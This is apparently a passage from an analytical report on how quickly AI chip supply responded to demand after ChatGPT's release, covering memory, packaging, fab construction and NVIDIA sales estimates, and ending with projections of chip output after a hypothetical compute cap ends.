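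Converting gigabytes into chips requires another correction, because newer chips use more memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the B200 has 192, and its successor, the B300, has 288. If NVIDIA switched entirely from H100s to B300s, suppliers would have to provide 3.6 times as many gigabytes to equip the same number of chips.

Gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory track computing power more closely than they track the number of chips, at least for the first Blackwell products. A B200 has 2.4 times the memory of an H100 and about 2.3 times its 16-bit performance, so computing power per gigabyte hardly changed. The B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200. Partly because memory per chip grew, memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

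The largest designers' supply of HBM grew faster than the market. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used about two-thirds of the world's HBM by value in the first quarter of 2024, or roughly $1.7 billion. By the last quarter of 2025 they used 97 percent, or $10.9 billion. Their supply grew about 6.5 times over that period, while the market grew 4.5 times. Export controls contributed to the difference by reducing Chinese purchases. The four designers can't increase their share much further, because other buyers now use only 3 percent.

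### Whether memory or packaging was scarcer

Packaging was probably a tighter limit than memory in 2023, as Patel and colleagues thought, although by October SK Hynix had sold out of HBM for 2024. Epoch AI found that memory replaced packaging as the main limit during 2025. The table shows the figures behind that finding, which are the shares of world supply that the four large designers used.

| Quarter | HBM | CoWoS | Probable limit |
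|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 64% | 98% | Packaging |
| Q1 2025 | 85% | 99% | Packaging |
| Q3 2025 | 92% | 86% | Memory |
| Q4 2025 | 97% | 84% | Memory |

The four designers also used only 64 to 68 percent of the world's HBM in the first three quarters of 2024, so packaging was probably the main limit then too. But these percentages combine all generations of HBM, so they can miss a shortage of the newest one. Samsung's older stacks count towards world supply even though they could not go into an H200. SK Hynix and Micron had both sold out for 2024, which suggests HBM3E was scarce even though HBM as a whole looked fairly plentiful. NVIDIA might not have been able to use much more packaging in late 2024 without another approved memory supplier.

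The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is also uncertain because Epoch AI assigns most of the memory in NVIDIA's year-end inventory to that quarter, and some of it may belong to other quarters. The annual totals support the same conclusion, since the four designers' share of HBM rose from about 66 percent in 2024 to 90 percent in 2025.

HBM is probably still in short supply in late 2026, although Epoch AI's quarterly estimates stop at the end of 2025. Suppliers have been moving to the next generation, HBM4, and SK Hynix planned to start mass production in 2025, according to The Korea Times (2025). Micron expected HBM4 to take even more wafers per bit than HBM3E, so switching reduces how much memory existing lines can make. New plants have had little time to add supply, since Micron expected no meaningful output from its Idaho plant before the fiscal year that began in September 2026. It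 is less certain that memory is still scarcer than packaging, because packaging was still holding back TSMC's customers in July.

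## Steps that needed new buildings

A new chip plant takes about two years on average from the start of construction to first production, and another one to two years to reach full output. So almost no plant that a company decided to build because of ChatGPT could add many chips by the end of 2025. Supply grew from 2023 to 2025 through existing lines, machines added in existing packaging buildings, memory lines converted to HBM, and plants that companies had started earlier. TSMC did not raise its total spending until 2025, and by 2026 its logic wafers were scarce too.

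Suppose TSMC had started building a plant on 20 July 2023, the day it announced its packaging expansion, with a site and permits ready. At the world average of 682 days from the start of construction to production, the plant would have begun producing on 1 June 2025. It would have reached full output between mid-2026 and mid-2027.

### From an empty site to full output

The company first needs land and permits. A large plant can occupy hundreds of acres, on ground with very little vibration and within reach of skilled workers and an international airport. Chipmakers often buy more land than they need at first, which lets them skip this step later, according to VerWey (2021) in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for a research centre at Georgetown University. In the United States they also need local and federal environmental permits, which CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*,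 an article from a Washington think tank, describes as slow and expensive to get.

Contractors then put up the shell, which is the building without its production machines, and fit out the clean rooms, where filters keep dust away from the wafers. VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40 percent of the cost of a new plant. Machines make up most of the rest, so a company that is unsure about demand can build the shell early and delay most of the spending.

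The site also needs water and electricity. A modern plant uses around five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. These needs can limit expansion even where land is available. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C. C. Wei said he worried about having enough electricity in Taiwan to expand.

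Next, specialists install the machines and connect them to power, gases and chemicals. Engineers run trial wafers until enough of the dies work, and customers test the chips. The company then adds machines and starts more wafers each month. Some of these steps overlap, because a company can order machines during construction, so adding up the longest estimate for each step overstates the total time.

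### What published construction times count

VerWey's study covers 635 plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or 1.9 years, from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, with Taiwan at 654 and the Americas at 736. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Plants designed for at least 100,000 wafers a month were close to the overall average, taking between 655 and 731 days on average in the five Asian regions that built them.

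The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, gives a much longer estimate of three to five years to build a chip plant. Both ranges can be right if they cover different stages. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, which also totals three to five. The longer range therefore probably includes either the ramp-up or the permits and design work that VerWey leaves out.

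| Figure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 2.1 years (VerWey, regional averages) | Construction begins | Production begins |
| 2.5 years (VerWey, United States, 2010 to 2020) | Construction begins | Production begins |
| 3.2 years (Exyte, United States) | Permits and design | First wafers |
| 3 to 5 years (TSMC, building plus ramp) | Work on a new plant begins | Ramp ends |
| 5 to 7 years (TSMC, July 2026) | Development of a new process begins | High-volume production |

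TechSpot reports that Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, estimates construction takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, compared with about 20 for one very large plant in Taiwan. Slow permits explain part of the gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, another reason is that American builders don't work around the clock.

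The five-to-seven-year figure is easy to misuse because Wei gave it for A14, a process TSMC was still developing. A company that wants more wafers from a process it already runs can skip the development work.

VerWey's averages are probably a little low for a leading-edge plant today. They include much simpler plants and measure the time only until first production, when output is still small. The study also counts only plants that had started production by December 2020, so it would miss a slow project that began in 2018 but include a fast one from the same year, which lowers the average for the last decade. However, it leaves out expansions of existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often choose and which may be faster.

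### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC announced its first advanced American plant in May 2020 and began construction near Phoenix in April 2021. Two years later, it still expected production in late 2024, despite trouble getting permits. In July 2023, TSMC pushed the date back to 2025 because it could not find enough workers with the skills to install the machines. It was sending technicians from Taiwan to train local workers.

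The plant entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, according to TSMC, ahead of the revised schedule. That was 42 to 44 months after construction began and about four and a half years after the announcement. At least 14 of those months came after the July 2023 warning, when the builders were only starting on the most advanced machines. Construction therefore explains only part of the delay. The plant added logic wafers before the end of 2025, but TSMC had decided to build it two and a half years before ChatGPT's release.

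The second Arizona plant is a closer match for the period. TSMC said on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, that it had started construction and planned to begin production in 2026. The building was complete by January 2026, and TSMC intended to install the machines that year. In October 2026 it brought the start of volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The plant will thus have taken more than four and a half years to reach volume production. TSMC could have built faster in Taiwan and was in no hurry during the slump of 2023, so this is an upper estimate of how long urgent construction takes.

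TSMC could respond faster where it was already building. By April 2023 it had switched a plant under construction in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, from 28-nanometre chips, a much older type, to advanced processes. By the last quarter of 2025 the plant was making 2-nanometre wafers in volume. That took at least 30 months from April 2023, but TSMC had always aimed to launch the 2-nanometre process in 2025, so construction may not have determined the date.

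### Memory and packaging plants

SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, shows how much time a company can lose before construction starts. The company announced the plant in September 2022 and planned to finish it in early 2025, but paused work during the memory slump. On 24 April 2024 it decided to go ahead and use the plant for DRAM, including HBM. It set aside 5.3 trillion won (nearly $4 billion) for construction, with completion planned for November 2025. It opened the clean room slightly early and was installing machines by October 2025, about 18 months after the decision.

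M15X therefore could not have produced HBM in volume before 2026. SK Hynix decided to resume construction 14 months after the first reports of surging HBM orders in February 2023, and that wait was almost as long as the construction. If the company had kept to its original schedule, the plant might have added to the memory supply in 2025, when memory became the scarcest component. But SK Hynix would have had to spend heavily while losing trillions of won a quarter.

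Micron's new plant in Boise, Idaho, is taking even longer. Micron announced it in September 2022 and in late 2025 expected the first wafers in mid-2027, almost five years after the announcement. Micron will then have to qualify the memory.

Packaging plants are simpler than wafer plants but have also taken years to build. TSMC began building its Zhunan packaging plant in 2020 and opened it in June 2023. On 25 July 2023 it announced another, at Tongluo in north-west Taiwan, at a cost of about 90 billion New Taiwan dollars ($2.9 billion). According to Taiwanese press reports, volume production there is due to start in 2027, four years after the announcement. In Arizona, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in January 2026.

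| Plant | Product | Decision or announcement | Volume output | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona plant | Logic | May 2020 | Last quarter of 2024 | About 4.5 years |
| SK Hynix, M15X | Memory | April 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | More than 1.7 years |
| TSMC, Tongluo | Packaging | July 2023 | 2027 (plan in 2023) | About 4 years |

The M15X interval is the shortest partly because SK Hynix already had the site and the plans. It also starts after the plant was first announced in 2022. Measured from that announcement, the plant took well over three years.

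The Tongluo date is a plan, and it is weak evidence of how fast TSMC could have built the plant, because the company still had unused space at Zhunan.

### Lithography machines

A finished clean room cannot make chips without lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Leading-edge logic and the newest DRAM need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Delivering one EUV machine takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to VerWey.

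ASML has generally put its lead time at 12 to 18 months. Its accounts give a similar figure. At the end of 2023 it had unfilled orders of about €39 billion, and it had sold €27.6 billion of equipment and services that year:

39 ÷ 27.6 = 1.4 years, or about 17 months of sales

This is only a rough guide to the wait for a new machine, since some customers order well before they want delivery.

ASML's orders are good evidence that chipmakers saw little need for extra wafer capacity in 2023. ASML took €30.7 billion of orders in 2022, €20.0 billion in 2023 and €18.9 billion in 2024. In the third quarter of 2023, when NVIDIA's purchase commitments were climbing steeply, ASML's orders were only €2.6 billion, including €0.5 billion for EUV. EUV orders then jumped to €5.6 billion in the last quarter. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, those machines would have arrived between late 2024 and mid-2025,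 and customers still had to install them and process the first wafers.

Lithography adds to the total delay when the clean room is ready before the machines arrive. If a company orders the machines when construction starts, an 18-month wait is shorter than the average construction time of 22 months. If the clean room already exists, the full wait adds to the delay. The wait would also grow if several chipmakers ordered at once and ASML could not raise its output quickly.

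There was no clear sign in 2026 that a shortage of equipment was holding TSMC back. In April, an analyst said equipment supply was tight and asked Wei about EUV machines in particular. Wei said TSMC was happy with its suppliers' support. In July, Wendell Huang said TSMC prepared capacity with toolmakers well in advance and did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion. But both executives had a reason to reassure investors, and smaller chipmakers might have to wait behind a customer as large as TSMC.

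### When chipmakers raised their spending

For two years, ChatGPT had little effect on TSMC's capital spending, which covers both buildings and machines. In 2023 TSMC spent slightly less than $32 billion, the bottom of its planned range. The table combines figures TSMC gave in January 2026 with its later budget. The 2023 figure is TSMC's three-year total of $101 billion minus its spending in the other two years.

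| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (budget in July) | $60 billion to $64 billion |

TSMC had good reasons to wait while its wafer lines were partly idle. In July 2023, it expected AI processors' share of its revenue to rise from about 6 percent to the low teens within five years. AI chips reached a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025, after two years. The two definitions differ slightly, but the earlier one was broader, so demand if anything exceeded the forecast by more than these figures suggest.

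In January, TSMC budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026. Wei said he was "very nervous" about the sum and had spent months checking with cloud companies that the demand was real. In April the company expected to reach the top of the range, and in July it raised the range to the one in the table. It kept this budget in October, even though it raised its forecast for revenue growth to 44 percent (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). By the end of September it had spent $40.6 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025.

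Capacity will grow more slowly than spending. Huang said that adding capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more for 2-nanometre chips than for 3-nanometre ones. Plants outside Taiwan are also more expensive. In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the schedule would depend on the market, so it is unclear when the investment will lead to more chips.

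Memory makers raised their spending somewhat earlier. Micron's capital spending rose from about $7 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $8.1 billion in 2024 and $13.8 billion in 2025. SK Hynix approved its M15X plant in April 2024. Spending on new buildings mostly could not raise output within the period, though adding machines to existing ones could.

### The wafer shortage of 2026

Logic wafers had been plentiful in 2023, but by January 2026 Wei was calling TSMC's wafer supply the bottleneck for AI. Cloud companies had told him they had planned their electricity supply five or six years ahead and that he should concentrate on the silicon shortage. The following quarter, a JPMorgan analyst told him that TSMC's customers still considered wafers their biggest constraint.

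Wei said in January 2026 that the supply added by that year's budget would be "almost none" in 2026 and a little in 2027. TSMC was investing for 2028 and 2029, when he hoped the gap would narrow. Money committed in early 2026 would therefore begin to make a real difference after two to three years, which fits his estimate of how long a new plant takes.

Until then, TSMC has to get more output from its existing plants. It is raising productivity and converting 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre wafers. It also plans to close two old plants that use smaller wafers and reuse the space for advanced production. Converting the machines reduces 5-nanometre capacity, so customers who still want those wafers may get fewer of them.

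TSMC is also expanding its 3-nanometre capacity, although it normally stops adding lines to a process once it reaches its planned size. These are the dates it has given for the new plants:

| 3-nanometre plant | Planned volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, another plant announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
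| Kumamoto, Japan, second plant | 2028 |

The plant that TSMC announced in October 2026 would reach volume production 15 to 20 months after the announcement, much less than Wei's two to three years. TSMC probably had the site ready and may have started work before the announcement, which would be another reason not to measure construction time from a press release.

AI chip designers can still get more wafers by taking them from other customers, as they could in 2023. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61 percent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 66 percent in the second, while smartphones fell from 26 to 22 percent. Seasonal phone sales and higher prices may explain part of the shift. Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers, so a designer may be unable to get wafers sooner by paying more.

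Relief may also depend on how fast demand grows. In October TSMC was planning 13 advanced wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. But Wei said customers were still raising their requests and he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

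## Calculating the lag from shipment data

NVIDIA's quarterly sales of AI chips reached twice their late-2022 level about 8.5 months after ChatGPT's release, and five times that level after about 17.5 months. With the higher level of spring 2022 as the baseline, the same increases took about 11.5 and 23.5 months. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips, reaching five times its late-2022 level in about 11.5 months, because NVIDIA was also switching to more powerful chips.

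The fivefold increase is better evidence of how fast supply can expand, because it needed new packaging machines and the doubling did not.

### From revenue to chips

NVIDIA doesn't publish how many chips it sells each quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public dataset, infers the numbers from company accounts, news reports and analysts' estimates. It covers several chip designers, but NVIDIA accounts for most of the computing power, and the estimates for its chips are the most reliable.

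The calculation starts from the revenue that NVIDIA reports each quarter for computing products. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of this comes from hardware, divides it among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price:

chips of one model = computing revenue × hardware share × that model's share ÷ average price

Suppose computing revenue in a quarter of 2023 is $12 billion, 97 percent of it comes from hardware, and H100s account for three-quarters of the hardware revenue. At $30,700 each, that is about 284,000 H100s. Epoch AI's price range for 2023, $27,000 to $35,000, would give a count between 249,000 and 323,000.

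Each estimate has a 90 percent interval, a range that should contain the true number nine times out of ten. The top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. The intervals for NVIDIA's main chips are narrower, for example 356,000 to 501,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023.

Jensen Huang's sales figures provide a partial check on Epoch AI's model. He put sales outside China by October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells, while the model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than an independent match would be, because Epoch AI adjusted the model in response to NVIDIA's disclosure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the group fixed a programming error that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The corrected model estimated more Hoppers than NVIDIA had disclosed, so the group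 raised its price assumptions.

Estimates for other designers can change much more. In March 2026 the same group cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

### NVIDIA's sales by quarter

The table adds up Epoch AI's median estimates for NVIDIA's main data-centre chips, including the versions made for China. H100-equivalents are based on peak speeds for 8-bit operations, low-precision arithmetic that AI companies now use widely. Sales are in thousands.

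| Quarter | Chips | H100-equivalents | Months from ChatGPT's release to mid-quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226 | 71 | – |
| Q3 2022 | 221 | 74 | – |
| Q4 2022 | 174 | 77 | – |
| Q1 2023 | 152 | 92 | 2.5 |
| Q2 2023 | 274 | 212 | 5.5 |
| Q3 2023 | 400 | 343 | 8.5 |
| Q4 2023 | 466 | 450 | 11.5 |
| Q1 2024 | 690 | 571 | 14.5 |
| Q2 2024 | 873 | 682 | 17.5 |
| Q3 2024 | 1,066 | 832 | 20.5 |
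| Q4 2024 | 1,208 | 1,238 | 23.5 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,212 | 1,699 | 26.5 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,032 | 1,897 | 29.5 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,032 | 2,373 | 32.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 1,187 | 2,960 | 35.5 |

All but the last row use estimates generated on 28 January 2026. These cover only part of the final quarter of 2025, so reading that figure as a full quarter would make sales appear to collapse. The last row instead comes from dividing the spending in a later Epoch AI analysis by the price of each chip. The resulting computing power matches the 2.96 million H100-equivalents in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Without its inflation adjustment, the later analysis also implies about the same NVIDIA chip counts for earlier quarters as the January estimates.

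Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a further update to the sales data on 24 November 2026, so individual quarters may since have changed.

### Time to twice and five times the baseline

The lag runs from 30 November 2022 to the middle of the first quarter in which sales are at least two or five times those of an earlier baseline quarter.

| Baseline | Chips per quarter | Months to twice the baseline | Months to five times the baseline |
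|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 174,000 | 8.5 (Q3 2023) | 17.5 (Q2 2024) |
| Average of Q2 to Q4 2022 | 207,000 | 11.5 (Q4 2023) | 20.5 (Q3 2024) |
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 11.5 (Q4 2023) | 23.5 (Q4 2024) |

The baselines differ because NVIDIA sold 23 percent fewer chips in the last quarter of 2022 than in the second. Sales of the A100 had almost halved in a single quarter, and the H100 was only starting to replace it. Measuring the lag from that low point counts the recovery as growth. The late-2022 baseline is right for calculating how many more chips buyers received than when ChatGPT appeared, but the second-quarter baseline is better for calculating how fast suppliers can exceed the output they had already reached.

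A rough calculation suggests that NVIDIA could sell twice its late-2022 number of chips using TSMC's original packaging lines, but needed new machines, at TSMC or an outside packager, to sell five times as many. If about 30 H100 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, the twofold threshold takes about 3,900 wafers a month, and NVIDIA's share of the original lines was probably 4,800 to 5,400. The fivefold threshold takes about 9,700 wafers a month, more than the 8,000 to 9,000 those lines could process for all customers combined.

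Production times are consistent with this. With the middle production time of 27 weeks from wafer start to sale, a chip sold in mid-August 2023 began as a wafer in early February, when NVIDIA's orders were just starting to rise. A chip sold in mid-May 2024 began in early November 2023, long after orders had risen.

These lags are inexact because the method uses whole quarters, so it can only measure them in steps of three months. Linear interpolation between the midpoints of the quarters gives lags of about 7 and 17 months from the late-2022 baseline, and about 11 and 22 months from the spring baseline.

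The 17.5-month figure is especially fragile, because sales in the second quarter of 2024 exceeded five times the baseline by only about 3,000 chips. If A100s sold for $10,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, NVIDIA would have sold just over 200,000 chips in the baseline quarter. Sales would not have reached five times that level until the third quarter of 2024, after 20.5 months. They would still have doubled in the third quarter of 2023.

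An error that affects every quarter's count by the same proportion doesn't change the lags, because it cancels out when one quarter is divided by another. If every price were 10 percent too high, for example, all the counts would be too low by the same proportion.

### Calendar and fiscal quarters

NVIDIA's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. Epoch AI calculates calendar totals by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. This makes NVIDIA easier to compare with other companies but smooths out sudden changes.

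Reversing the step gives approximate sales for the original fiscal quarters:

| Fiscal quarter ending | Chips |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 220,000 |
| January 2023 | 150,000 |
| April 2023 | 155,000 |
| July 2023 | 330,000 |
| October 2023 | 430,000 |
| January 2024 | 480,000 |
| April 2024 | 790,000 |

Sales more than doubled from the quarter ending in April 2023 to the quarter ending in July 2023. Measured from the quarter ending in January 2023, sales reached twice the baseline after 6.5 months and five times the baseline after 15.5 months. Both lags are two months shorter than in the calendar version.

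The calendar figures hide some of this because their fourth quarter of 2022 includes October, when NVIDIA was still selling many A100s. They also shift part of the May 2023 jump into the following quarter. The fiscal figures are closer to what NVIDIA reported, though nobody outside the company knows how sales were distributed within each quarter.

### The same lags in computing power

Measured in H100-equivalents, NVIDIA's sales reached twice their late-2022 level in the second quarter of 2023, a lag of 5.5 months, and five times that level in the fourth quarter, a lag of 11.5 months. The total computing power sold hardly changed during 2022 because the first H100s made up for the fall in A100 sales, so using spring 2022 as the baseline gives the same lags.

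The 5.5-month figure is a poor measure of the response to ChatGPT. At the middle pace, chips sold in mid-May 2023 came from wafers that TSMC started in early November 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Much of the rise also came from the planned change to the H100.

Google's TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Broadcom, provide a second case. Epoch AI's estimates for them begin partway through the last quarter of 2022, so the first usable baseline is the first quarter of 2023, when Google received about 25,000 H100-equivalents. Deliveries reached twice that level in the third quarter of 2023 and five times in the second quarter of 2024, or 8.5 and 17.5 months after ChatGPT's release. With the same baseline quarter, NVIDIA reached these multiples 5.5 and 14.5 months after the release. The comparison is rough because Google's deliveries passed the doubling threshold by only 2 percent and the uncertainty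 intervals on its estimates are wide.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter across all chip designers grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. NVIDIA's sales rose 5.8-fold between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023. That rate is a poor basis for projections because it reflected a recovery from a slump, a new chip design and spare packaging capacity.

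### Why chip counts levelled off in 2025

NVIDIA sold about as many chips in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier, but they provided 2.4 times as much computing power in total, mostly because sales shifted from Hopper to the larger Blackwell packages, which each have two logic dies. The table shows sales in thousands.

| Quarter | H100 and H200 | H20 | Blackwell | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
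| Q4 2024 | 681 | 325 | 201 | 1,409 |
| Q1 2025 | 329 | 362 | 521 | 1,733 |
| Q2 2025 | 228 | 153 | 651 | 1,684 |
| Q3 2025 | 127 | 17 | 888 | 1,920 |
| Q4 2025 | 23 | 0 | 1,164 | 2,351 |

The number of logic dies rose by two-thirds over the year. A CoWoS wafer holds about 18 Blackwell packages, compared with 30 for Hopper, so NVIDIA's chips would have needed about 45 percent more packaging wafers at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. So the factories were still producing more even though the number of finished chips was flat.

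Epoch AI counts each Blackwell as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, while NVIDIA's 16-bit specifications for a standalone B200 give 2.3. Epoch's figure is probably higher because NVIDIA sells most Blackwells in rack-scale systems, where each chip is rated about 10 percent faster.

American export controls also lowered the chip count. The H20 was a Hopper chip weakened for sale in China, equivalent to 0.15 of an H100. The United States banned its export in April 2025, and its sales fell from 362,000 in the first quarter to 17,000 in the third. Excluding the H20, NVIDIA's sales were roughly flat from late 2024 to mid-2025 and then grew by 35 percent in six months.

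The model may undercount Blackwells, since Huang's figure is 18 percent higher. Raising the Blackwell count by that much in every quarter would still leave total chip sales in the third quarter of 2025 slightly below those of late 2024, so the plateau up to that point is probably real. With the higher count, sales would have risen more strongly in the last quarter.

NVIDIA sold about 16 percent more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but their combined computing power was 2.7 times as high. This 2.7-fold increase matches Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in newly installed computing power worldwide. Chip counts therefore greatly understate the growth in supply.

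### When the shortage eased

The lag could also end when buyers no longer have to wait. The evidence for this end point is thinner.

In July 2023, the H100 was sold out until the first quarter of 2024, so a new buyer faced a wait of roughly five to eight months. A widely read August post, *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), suggested that AI might be "bottlenecked by the supply of GPUs". Timothy Arcuri noted shorter lead times in February 2024, about 15 months after ChatGPT's release.

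Prices fell later. According to Epoch AI, the Financial Times quoted a SemiAnalysis estimate in September 2024 that NVIDIA was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent cuts. Counting from ChatGPT's release to that report, the H100 shortage took about 22 months to ease.

A price cut doesn't prove that AI chips in general had become plentiful. Huang had quoted prices for Blackwell in March 2024, and some customers may have stopped buying H100s to wait for it. TSMC was still short of packaging throughout the year. Epoch AI's small set of public listings for H100 servers shows prices of around $35,000 per chip, with no clear trend.

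Scarcity was widespread again by November 2025. DIGITIMES Asia's *Nvidia sees a US$500bn Blackwell–Rubin pipeline through 2026* reported that cloud companies had sold out and that demand for AI infrastructure exceeded supply. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said rental prices had risen 20 percent for the H100 and nearly 15 percent for the A100 since the start of 2026.

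NVIDIA first shipped the A100 in 2020, and rental prices for old chips normally fall as better ones arrive. Kress had a reason to stress the price increase, because customers will pay more for chips that keep their value. But independent analysts describe the same imbalance between supply and demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still said demand for chips was outstripping supply.

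The H100 shortage eased during 2024, and a broader shortage followed about a year later. A sales threshold is a better end point than the end of a shortage for measuring how long factories took to respond, because a later rise in demand can't change when sales reached the threshold.

### The stages side by side

The table lists the main lags. Ranges reflect different baselines or estimates, and the last column gives a judgement of how well the evidence supports each figure.

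| Start | End | Months | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | NVIDIA's orders to suppliers rise sharply | 2 to 5 | NVIDIA's accounts | High |
| TSMC starts a wafer | NVIDIA sells the chip | 5 to 8 | SIA, Epoch AI | Medium |
| ChatGPT's release | NVIDIA's chip sales reach twice the baseline | 6.5 to 11.5 | Epoch AI | Medium |
| ChatGPT's release | NVIDIA's chip sales reach five times the baseline | 15.5 to 23.5 | Epoch AI | Medium |
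| ChatGPT's release | Computing power sold reaches five times the baseline | about 11.5 | Epoch AI | Medium |
| Request for more CoWoS | Packaging capacity is twice its level at the time | 8 to 11 | Shilov, Epoch AI | Low to medium |
| Request for more CoWoS | Packaging capacity is twice its end-2023 level | 14 to 18.5 | Epoch AI | Medium |
| Micron reports strong HBM demand | Micron ships HBM3E in volume | 9 | Micron | High |
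| Construction of a plant begins | The plant starts production | 19 to 26 | VerWey | Medium |
| A new plant starts production | The plant reaches full output | 12 to 24 | TSMC | Medium |
| ChatGPT's release | The press reports H100 price cuts | about 22 | Epoch AI | Low |

A well-documented date can still be a poor measure of capacity. Micron's nine months, for example, include the time needed to test a new product.

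### Errors that distort the results

The lag is the length of the slowest path, because TSMC's packaging expansion, the memory makers' expansion and the production of logic wafers all happened at the same time. The packaging request became known after 4.6 months, packaging capacity doubled about 10 months later, and a chip then took about two months to go from packaging to sale, which makes a total of between 16 and 17 months. The most common mistake is to add the overlapping stages together. Adding 4.6 months before the packaging request, 10 for packaging, 9 for Micron's memory and 6 for making a chip gives almost 30 months.

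This result agrees well with the sales data. If NVIDIA kept 60 percent of the doubled capacity, it could package about 918,000 H100s a quarter, slightly more than five times what it sold in late 2022. The two calculations rely on mostly different estimates, so their agreement gives some support to both.

Revenue makes supply seem to have responded faster than it did, because the average chip became more expensive. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue reached five times its late-2022 level in the quarter to January 2024, 12.5 months after ChatGPT's release. The number of chips sold took three months longer to grow fivefold, by the same fiscal calendar. Unit counts can also mislead. Huang's original figure of 6 million Blackwells counted each of the two dies in a package as a separate chip, so the total was 3 million packages.

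Confusing fiscal years with calendar years can cause a larger error. NVIDIA's fiscal 2024 ended in January 2024, so almost all of that year's sales fell in calendar 2023. Plotting them against calendar 2024 adds about 11 months to the lag.

Export controls create a gap between the number of chips made and the number NVIDIA sells. When a ban leaves NVIDIA holding finished chips, the company writes off their value, and they may never appear in a sales-based series even though making them used wafers, memory and packaging. Epoch AI corrects for these write-downs when it estimates component use. It also cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers. That is more than half a normal quarter's sales.

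The hardest error to remove is growth that NVIDIA and its suppliers had planned before ChatGPT. The thresholds above use a fixed baseline, which assumes that sales would otherwise have stayed at their 2022 level. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Suppose that quarterly sales would have grown at that rate without the surge:

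expected sales after t months = 77,000 H100-equivalents × 2.3^(t ÷ 12)

Here t is the time since the middle of the fourth quarter of 2022. Actual sales first reached twice the expected level in the third quarter of 2023, three months later than with a fixed baseline. They never reached five times that level, and even in the last quarter of 2025 they were only 3.2 times as high as expected. The 2.3-fold rate includes some growth from the boom, so it probably overstates the earlier trend, and the true effect of the surge lies between the two calculations.

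## Applying the lags to the end of a compute cap

After a compute cap ended, the wait for more AI chips would depend mainly on what the cap had limited. If it limited only training, developers could start large runs on chips they already owned. If it limited chip output but left working lines idle, output could double in five to eight months. Doubling would take roughly one to two years if companies had to put machines back into empty buildings, and two to four years if they had to build new plants.

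The times in the table run from the day the cap ends, assuming no advance notice, until chip sales reach twice or five times the level allowed under the cap.

| What the cap left in place | Twice the capped output | Five times the capped output |
|---|---|---|
| All chips and factories (only training was limited) | No wait | No wait |
| Idle lines in working order | 5 to 8 months | 5 to 19 months |
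| Buildings, but not the packaging and memory machines | 10 to 21 months | 22 to 34 months |
| No suitable buildings | 27 to 50 months | 36 to 68 months |

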